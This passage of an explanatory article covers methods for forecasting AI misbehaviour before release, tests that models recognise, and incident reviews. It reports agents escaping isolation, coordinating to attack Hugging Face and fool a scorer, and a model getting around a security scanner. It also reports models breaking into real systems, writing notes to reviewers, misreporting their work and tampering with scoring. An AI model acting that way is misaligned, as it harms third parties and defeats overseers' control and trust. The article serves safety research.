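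4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the AI model that classifies replies, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same classifier to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If a user spent six messages planning a wedding and then asked for a budget, for example, the new model receives the conversation up to and including that request, with the old model's replies, and writes the budget itself. The situations come from real conversations, so nobody has to invent them. The team analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished work.

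### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older method, which Williams and colleagues used for comparison, also starts from real conversations, but only difficult ones in which earlier models misbehaved. If a new model does worse on these than its predecessor, the method predicts that the misbehaviour will become more common after release.

Both methods forecast changes in nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases, making 27 forecasts each. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the older method in 7 (54%). The gap is smaller across all 27 cases, where the simulation was right in 20 and the older method in 16.

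The 92% figure is accurate, but it comes from only 13 cases. Four are from GPT-5.4, the only release that the team forecast without seeing the outcome. The other nine are from releases whose results already existed when the team applied the method. Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremist content, where it recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for every model and so predicted no change. When the team included misaligned actions such as lying about tools, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

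The size of the rates is harder to predict than their direction. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 have the same median error, and 15 of them were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The table shows four of those five and two of the best forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

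| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

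The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's rate. But it was closer than an assumption of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and on the measure that the team had registered in advance, it was no better on average. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11, but a developer can't tell before release which rates those will be.

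GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, which is known as calculator hacking. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release, their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could probably have learned of it in time by using this method. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the team already knew about calculator hacking and still forecast a rate 21 times too low.

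Most of that error seems to have come from the software, because the simulation ran the model through a different system from the one that serves the public. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should reproduce the real rates if the simulation is faithful. They estimate that without this fault, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the fault. Another developer could look for such faults before a release by replaying its current model on that model's own conversations, because the developer already knows the true rates.

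### New uses, long conversations and agents

Replay can only test a model on what people have already asked. If a developer gives its chatbot a memory or access to bank accounts, no old conversation will include the new feature. Users also bring new kinds of problems to a model once they find it can handle them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would hold up after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even without such a change, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The team also left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

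The method also generates only one reply per conversation. Everything before that reply comes from the old model, so the simulation misses cases where the new model would have gradually led the conversation in a stranger direction. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the team's estimates in early experiments, so this drift may matter little for the average rate of common misbehaviour. But Bing's trouble arose in a small share of very long chats, which a person playing a lonely user can still explore with the new model.

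Agents, which run programs and edit files as well as talk, are harder to test. The developer can't easily recreate every file and website as it was, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' responses. This model can read the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

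OpenAI has since used simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Classifiers find some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that was harder to see, although OpenAI's other tests also point to better conduct.

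Outside researchers don't have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly picked which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

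Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The predicted rate of GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was close to the real one, even though people wrote the WildChat messages before the model existed. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to work as an agent. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Public chats are good enough for outsiders to roughly check a chatbot's behaviour, but they are a poor guide to an agent's.

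### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. This limit is consistent with the team's samples of about 200,000 conversations for each of the three older models. But a behaviour at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

A test that finds no problem offers little reassurance here, because it can easily miss rare behaviour, as Bing's testers could have. Something that occurs once in 100,000 messages has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000, yet should occur about 100 times in ten million. The developer would need to test about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

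Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a bad reply, rather than only recording whether it did. A language model's replies vary, so a prompt that it usually refuses might produce dangerous instructions once in 5,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Developers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same prompt. For one particular reply, they can calculate it directly from the model's probabilities for each word.

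The riskiest prompts matter most, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive numbers that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The invented example below uses just two measured values to show how the forecast works.

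| Riskiest one prompt in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts multiplied the second column by 0.75, so the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase. A developer that tested 1,000 prompts and saw no bad replies would learn from the forecast that 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces a bad reply about once in 50 tries.

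Risks can also add up when no single prompt is very dangerous. If people send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler statistical method did worse and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

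These results are impressive for such small samples, but they mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to calculate. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled many replies and looked for a telltale word. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether any prompt would work more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model under different standing instructions would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions. Developers need these forecasts when a small test contains no misaligned choices, and in those cases the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points.

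The formula assumes that the public's prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test it on prompts from a different source, or on deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the test. Someone also has to name a behaviour before the method can forecast it. For example, a developer could use it to estimate how likely its chatbot is to profess love to a user in a million conversations, but only if someone had already thought of that possibility.

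### Searching for risky kinds of request

A developer can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Automated searches often find an exact string of words that breaks a model but that real users are unlikely to type. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for whole categories of request instead. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If the model often misbehaves across a category, it will probably do so when a member of the public sends a new request of that kind.

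One small model learned to invent realistic categories of requests, and another learned to write requests that fit them. Both were trained on 1.4 million messages that real people had sent to chatbots or written for similar datasets. For each of 12 rules, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", a third model scored how badly a reply broke the rule. A filter could discard requests that openly asked for bad behaviour.

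One of the two search methods starts with random categories and keeps the five requests that drew the worst replies. A strong language model describes what they have in common. The program then writes new requests that share some of these features, adds some random ones, keeps the worst five again, and repeats. The other method uses reinforcement learning to train the model that invents categories, rewarding it when a category produces bad replies. With 102,400 requests per search, both methods found much worse categories than random sampling did for every model and rule tested. The first method needed fewer requests, but the second usually found slightly worse behaviour in the end.

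Some of the results would be hard to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested felonies, such as staging insurance claims, when users asked for ten short business ideas for the grey market in cars, which is unofficial but legal. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote fondly about its childhood in China when users asked for an essay on the Spring Festival. Llama-3.1-8B was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity if the user asked for a timeline of future technology in Chinese, formatted as a list. Rahn and colleagues suspect that training on separate batches of examples teaches models accidental links between a topic, a language and a format. Someone role-playing the assistant would not have these links and would find their effects very hard to predict.

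The study doesn't show how often these failures occur in real use. Its numerical comparisons with random sampling also included requests that deliberately sought bad behaviour, because the researchers filtered these out only when looking for surprising examples. They used only the first message of each conversation, so the method won't detect changes in a model's behaviour over a long chat. A developer could combine the method with replay by counting how many past conversations fall into each risky category. A category where the model misbehaves half the time may matter less than one where it misbehaves 1% of the time, if the second is a thousand times more common.

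### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption can fail when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model might refuse a dangerous request because its reasoning identifies the request as a test, then comply when a real user makes the same request.

Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify records of the model's behaviour as coming from a test or from real use. The copies classified between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary tests as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. References to an alignment test appeared in GPT-5.2's own reasoning in 26.8% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, but in fewer than 0.02% of both real and simulated conversations. Reasoning about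 how someone might grade or monitor the reply was also far more common in most of the tests than in real or simulated conversations.

Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues. It helps less with tests of rare and dangerous opportunities, such as an agent finding an unprotected password to its own servers. Past conversations contain few of these, so testers usually have to invent them, and invented situations are easier to recognise as tests.

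Later models have made the measurements harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found reasoning about alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. This could mean that the model recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised them without mentioning it. According to Transformer, Apollo reported higher rates of awareness for Astra and concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI similarly cautioned that the absence of observed failures in its own results doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

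### How much a clean result proves

Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Its *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* examines what a developer should conclude when it searches hard for bad behaviour and finds none. The argument concerns scheming models, which deliberately try to get around their developers' safety measures.

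The strength of a clean result depends on its Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(clean result if the model isn't scheming) / P(clean result if it is)

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. If an honest model always passes the test and a scheming one passes half the time, the Bayes factor is 2. A pass changes the odds to 1 to 8, which is an 11% chance of scheming. If the test instead gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of model, the factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A pass then changes the odds to 1 to 36, which is a chance of about 3%. Redwood wants a factor of about 20, which would lower the chance to just over 1%. It considers a factor of 2 plausible for this kind of testing but thinks even 10 would be very hard to reach.

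A scheming model could pass tests by misbehaving only when its situation seems too detailed for anyone to have faked, for instance after a million words of real company files. It could also misbehave very rarely, which doesn't require it to recognise tests. Redwood estimates that a developer can test about 0.1% as many inputs as the model will receive after release, so a model that misbehaves rarely enough will probably pass and still do harm later.

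Searching harder doesn't solve the problem, because almost any model will do something bad if a program tries enough strange prompts. The developer then has to decide whether it has found a scheming model or confused an honest one. Running more tests also helps less than it might seem to, because a model that recognises one artificial situation will probably recognise the others. Ten tests with a factor of 2 would have a combined factor of 1,024 only if they were independent.

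Redwood's factors are judgements, and nobody has measured them on real scheming models. Redwood acknowledges that a careless schemer might fail an easy test. Finding clear sabotage would be strong evidence of scheming, even though finding none is only weak evidence against it. The argument also applies much less to most failures in this field. The flattering version of GPT-4o wasn't hiding anything, so a few hundred conversations about bad business plans would almost certainly have exposed the flattery. For a model like that, a clean result is good evidence about the situations tested, and the main worry is the situations left out.

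### What people can still contribute

Automated red-teaming can test many more prompts than people can. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) found tens of thousands of varied failures without anyone writing the prompts by hand, though its method is not guaranteed to find every important one. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), human participants tried to make a chatbot produce toxic replies, but none got a reply that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.5. The automated search got a reply that scored 0.99 with the question "How do I find out if my cat is a good friend of mine?" The chatbot had explained that cats cannot be friends with humans. Few people would call that toxic, so someone still needs to read what a search finds before the developer acts on it.

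A human point of view can also help the search itself. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an AI attacker wrote prompts in the character of different people. Playing red-teaming experts raised its success rate by about 45% over an existing automated method. Playing ordinary users made its prompts more varied but less successful. An AI invented the characters, so this is only indirect evidence of what real experts or users would add.

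People also choose most of what automated tools look for. OpenAI's automated audit is an exception, but it searched only conversations with existing products. Immersion and role-play are most useful where past conversations contain little relevant material: features that don't exist yet, long emotional conversations, and agents with access they have never had.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. An exercise in which people role-played an agent stuck on an impossible task could plausibly have suggested this test before the break-in, though that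 is easy to say in hindsight.

A developer could test whether its exercises are still worth running by giving people and machines the same number of model runs. One group would propose situations after a day of role-play, another would spend the same amount of time listing ideas without role-play, and an automated search would choose its own. Judges who don't know where each situation came from would then count the serious failures that only one of the three methods found. Before running a deployment simulation, the developer could also ask staff to predict which kinds of misbehaviour will change by a factor of at least 1.5. Staff know what was new in the training, and their predictions could be compared with the assumption that nothing will change, which is hard to beat.

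## Acting on the findings and learning from what was missed

Red-teamers can find a blind spot without changing anything if the finding reaches the wrong person or arrives after the company has announced a launch date. Before the first session, a developer should decide who will receive the findings, which findings will delay a release, and who may overrule the delay. People agree on such rules more easily when they don't yet know which product the rules will delay.

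### Deciding in advance who can stop a release

A company might adopt rules like these invented ones:

| Finding | Who hears about it | What happens by default | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acts outside its permissions on a real system | Safety and security staff on call, immediately | They stop the run | Head of safety |
| A behaviour exceeds its agreed limit in tests | Head of safety, the same day | The release waits for a fix and a new test | Chief executive, after telling the board |
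| Several testers independently report that something feels off | A named investigator, the same day | The investigator gets two days before launch | Head of safety |
| Role-play suggests a serious failure that nobody has tested | Testing team, within a week | Staff forecast the result, then run the test | Testing lead |

Anyone who overrules a default should write down the reason and a forecast, such as a 5% chance that users will report the behaviour within a month. The company can then score the forecasts of people who dismiss warnings as well as those of people who give them.

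Warnings can fail to reach the people who make the decision. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice or that the engineers still opposed the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the meeting had required them to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe.

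After one of the incidents described below, OpenAI adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Boisjoly thought it should. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing down which behaviours require escalation and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

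Organisers can also overrule a red team by changing the exercise. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the simulated American fleet early on. Thousands of troops were still waiting to train, so the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do, and he gave up his command. His plan was never tried in a real war, so we don't know whether it would have worked. A developer in this position can also restart the session, but it should keep the first result and report it separately.

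Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015), which draws on interviews with practitioners, lists support from the person in charge first among its conditions for a useful red team. It also advises organisations not to use red teams too often. The advice is sensible, but it comes from case histories. The best-known of these are about warnings that proved right, because people rarely write books about false alarms, such as engineers wrongly delaying a launch.

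### Weighing unease against good results

OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it, although some testers had felt that something was off. To judge whether unease like theirs should outweigh good results, a company has to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of being wrong. Let p be the chance of a serious problem, L the cost of releasing it, and C the cost of a delay that would find and fix it. Waiting is worthwhile if

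p > C / L

If releasing a serious problem does as much damage as five weeks of delay, and finding and fixing it takes one week, delaying an update is worthwhile when the chance of a problem is above 20%. In the invented example of two laboratories, Laboratory A should delay when its testers are uneasy, because a problem was 40% likely in those cases. Laboratory B should launch, because the chance there was only 12.5%. Over 40 updates, delaying whenever testers were uneasy would take Laboratory A ten weeks and prevent damage equal to 20 weeks of delay. Laboratory B would lose 32 weeks to prevent the same damage.

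The A/B test for GPT-4o was unlikely to catch flattery, but a better test can outweigh testers' unease. When testers at Laboratory A are uneasy, the odds of a problem are 4 to 6. If 90% of sound updates pass a test and only 15% of faulty ones do, a pass lowers the odds to 1 to 9, which is a 10% chance, and the laboratory can reasonably launch despite its testers' doubts. (This assumes that the test and the testers make unrelated mistakes.)

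A quick check is often better than either launching immediately or waiting a week. Suppose the check takes a day and finds half of all serious problems, and each problem it finds takes a week to fix. It is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious problem is above about 7%. Laboratory B should therefore run the check on every update, regardless of what its testers feel.

Vague warnings are also easier to act on when doing so sacrifices little work. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version, after changing the training tasks that had encouraged the habit. It didn't have to prove that the notes would lead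 to anything dangerous, because a false alarm would have wasted only three days of training.

False alarms also affect how people treat later warnings. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises), but reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives. By spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and reviewers in that position may well start to assume that flags are mistaken. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate. Stricter rules for dismissal would probably fail without more accurate flags, because reviewers would soon have more flags than they could investigate.

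### Reviewing a surprise

A review of an unexpected behaviour should start with the forecasts, alerts, test plans and staff messages that predate it. Reviewers use these to reconstruct what each person knew and when. They then list every assumption that failed and decide whether nobody had imagined the situation, someone had judged it unlikely, or someone had known and the organisation hadn't acted. They should judge each assumption separately, because a company can ignore a warning about one part of an event and never have imagined the rest.

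Next, the reviewers ask whether immersion, role-play or replay could have raised the problem. Everyone will be inclined to say yes in hindsight, so a fairer test is to give people who don't know the outcome 20 old alerts, including the one that mattered, and ask which runs they would have stopped. If they pick the right one along with 15 harmless ones, the alert was less obvious than it now seems. For a famous incident, the organiser can disguise names and details, as Green did with his conflicts.

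METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed questions for independent investigations of misbehaving AI agents. As The Decoder reported, investigators would find out which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning changed, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

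Reviewers should also test their explanation where they can. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments, which let a model score well by cheating, had contributed to its incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such environments, and in simulations the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment makes the explanation credible, but it shows only that cheating in training can cause such behaviour. Anthropic doesn't claim that this was the only cause of the incidents.

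### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's long-running model published results that it had been told to keep internal. It also tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model found a way around the block. OpenAI notes that the model openly described what it was doing in comments to the user and in its reasoning.

This blind spot concerned the model's persistence. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction, and many safeguards checked only one action at a time. The company has published no forecasts, so outsiders can't tell whether nobody had imagined the problem or someone had thought it unlikely. Immersion did reveal it, since the failures emerged when staff used the model under monitoring. Role-play might have revealed it too, if a security specialist had played the model and been free to keep trying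 for a day. Replaying the final steps of older models' sessions would have been less useful, because those models gave up too early to show the problem. The new model would have had to attempt the same tasks from the start.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and training to correct this helped the new model stay within its limits. An organiser could test for this forgetting by giving a model a restriction and checking whether it still obeys after ten hours of work.

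When OpenAI replayed the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed a few actions, all of which OpenAI rated low in severity. One was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. Reviewers should rate a near miss like this by what would have happened if the command had worked. OpenAI couldn't fully undo the unauthorised publication. It withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already adopted the method, and several later record-breaking entries to the same contest cite it.

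OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, its staff found evidence that its agents had taken part in a much more serious incident. Until then, the company had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used the models for coding, and less during training and tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in environments meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the scores reflect what the models can do. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation from each other, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700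 of them joined the attack.

Its staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier. Around 26 May, a team noticed an agent using such a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents doing the same in a run of the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline, made repairs, and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed on 11 July.

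In much of this, someone knew but the organisation didn't act, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The decision of 27 June is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff received that month or how many were harmless. The on-call team may have been applying a rule that had worked well until then. The new 30-minute rule would probably have stopped that run if the alert had counted as severe, because the responders had established that the activity was real.

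OpenAI seems to have had a different kind of blind spot about the scale of the cooperation. It calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and it has published nothing to suggest that anyone there expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves.

Role-play could plausibly have revealed the first steps. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If an organiser gave ten players in separate rooms an impossible task and access to the same folder, one of them might well leave a note for the others. But ten people playing for an hour would not have revealed that hundreds of agents could divide up the work for days.

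Reading transcripts was more promising, since OpenAI later searched its training records and found agents sharing information without permission in increasingly serious ways as training went on. Replaying users' conversations would have been little help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. A simulation of public use could therefore have correctly indicated that the product was safe but missed the danger in the laboratory.

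The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer that accepts OpenAI's explanation will hide the answers more carefully, but one that accepts Wijk and colleagues' explanation also has to remove impossible tasks and protect the scorer.

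Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, though most seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity. They spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. They agreed on the questions with OpenAI, which set the dates and could remove non-public information from their report. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's handling of the attack and its planned fixes. So the only detailed public account of why OpenAI missed the warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Other inquiries may add to it. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

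OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring to training and tests. It calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that is for an attack it already understood. It did less well in a new incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a restriction and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert reached OpenAI after 15 minutes but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. Detection had improved a great deal since the summer, when the attack went on for days, but stopping the run was still slow, and it isn't clear whether people or tools caused the delay.

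### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes hacking exercises run with an outside partner, Irregular. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the exercises connected to the internet, although Anthropic had assumed they were not and had told the models so. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, and one model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real machines.

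The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the earliest of them in April. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of these six. Once somebody thought to search specifically for signs of internet access, Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting.

The false assumption was about the test environment, and a simple check of the connection would have exposed it. Anthropic hasn't reported whether anyone suggested beforehand that the assumption might be wrong. In its August post, the company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

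Role-play could have raised the question of what a model does when its instructions are wrong. The organiser would tell players that they had no internet access, then let them come across a real company's website. But the players' choices might have been falsely reassuring. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised from the effort needed to publish the harmful package that the exercise had become real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The older Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, while a newer internal model stopped once it realised the same thing. A player who assumed the models would act as they would themselves would most likely have predicted the internal model's behaviour and missed that of the other two.

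Anthropic's view of the cause changed within a month. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In August it added that the models seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them keep going, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so this part of the problem was already known in general terms. The August account also better fits a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection can't explain that case.

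Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a model that finds a description to be false may conclude that the limit no longer applies. An instruction still applies even if the model discovers that it has access. Anthropic was planning an independent review by METR when it announced these changes.

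### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, internal testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

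According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better in another respect, as it was less likely to leave a difficult task unfinished. OpenAI had faced a similar choice over GPT-4o, when a model had improved in ways that users would notice but got worse in a way that was harder to see. This time the warning was much easier to act on, because it covered particular behaviours, compared them with the previous model's, and came from tests of qualities that OpenAI already required. The company had also just been through a summer of public incidents, so it is hard to tell how much the decision not to launch was due to the tests and how much to the pressure.

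Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the delay was necessary, since the public never used the model. OpenAI also hasn't published what its staff expected the tests to show. The company plans to investigate why the model got worse and to keep refining it.

Tests written after an incident can also be too narrow. The earlier GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target on the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. But Mint reported that the AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Before relying on a test like OpenAI's, a developer could ask people who know only the general lesson of the incident to invent ten situations that look nothing like it. The developer could then forecast the results and test the model in those situations too.
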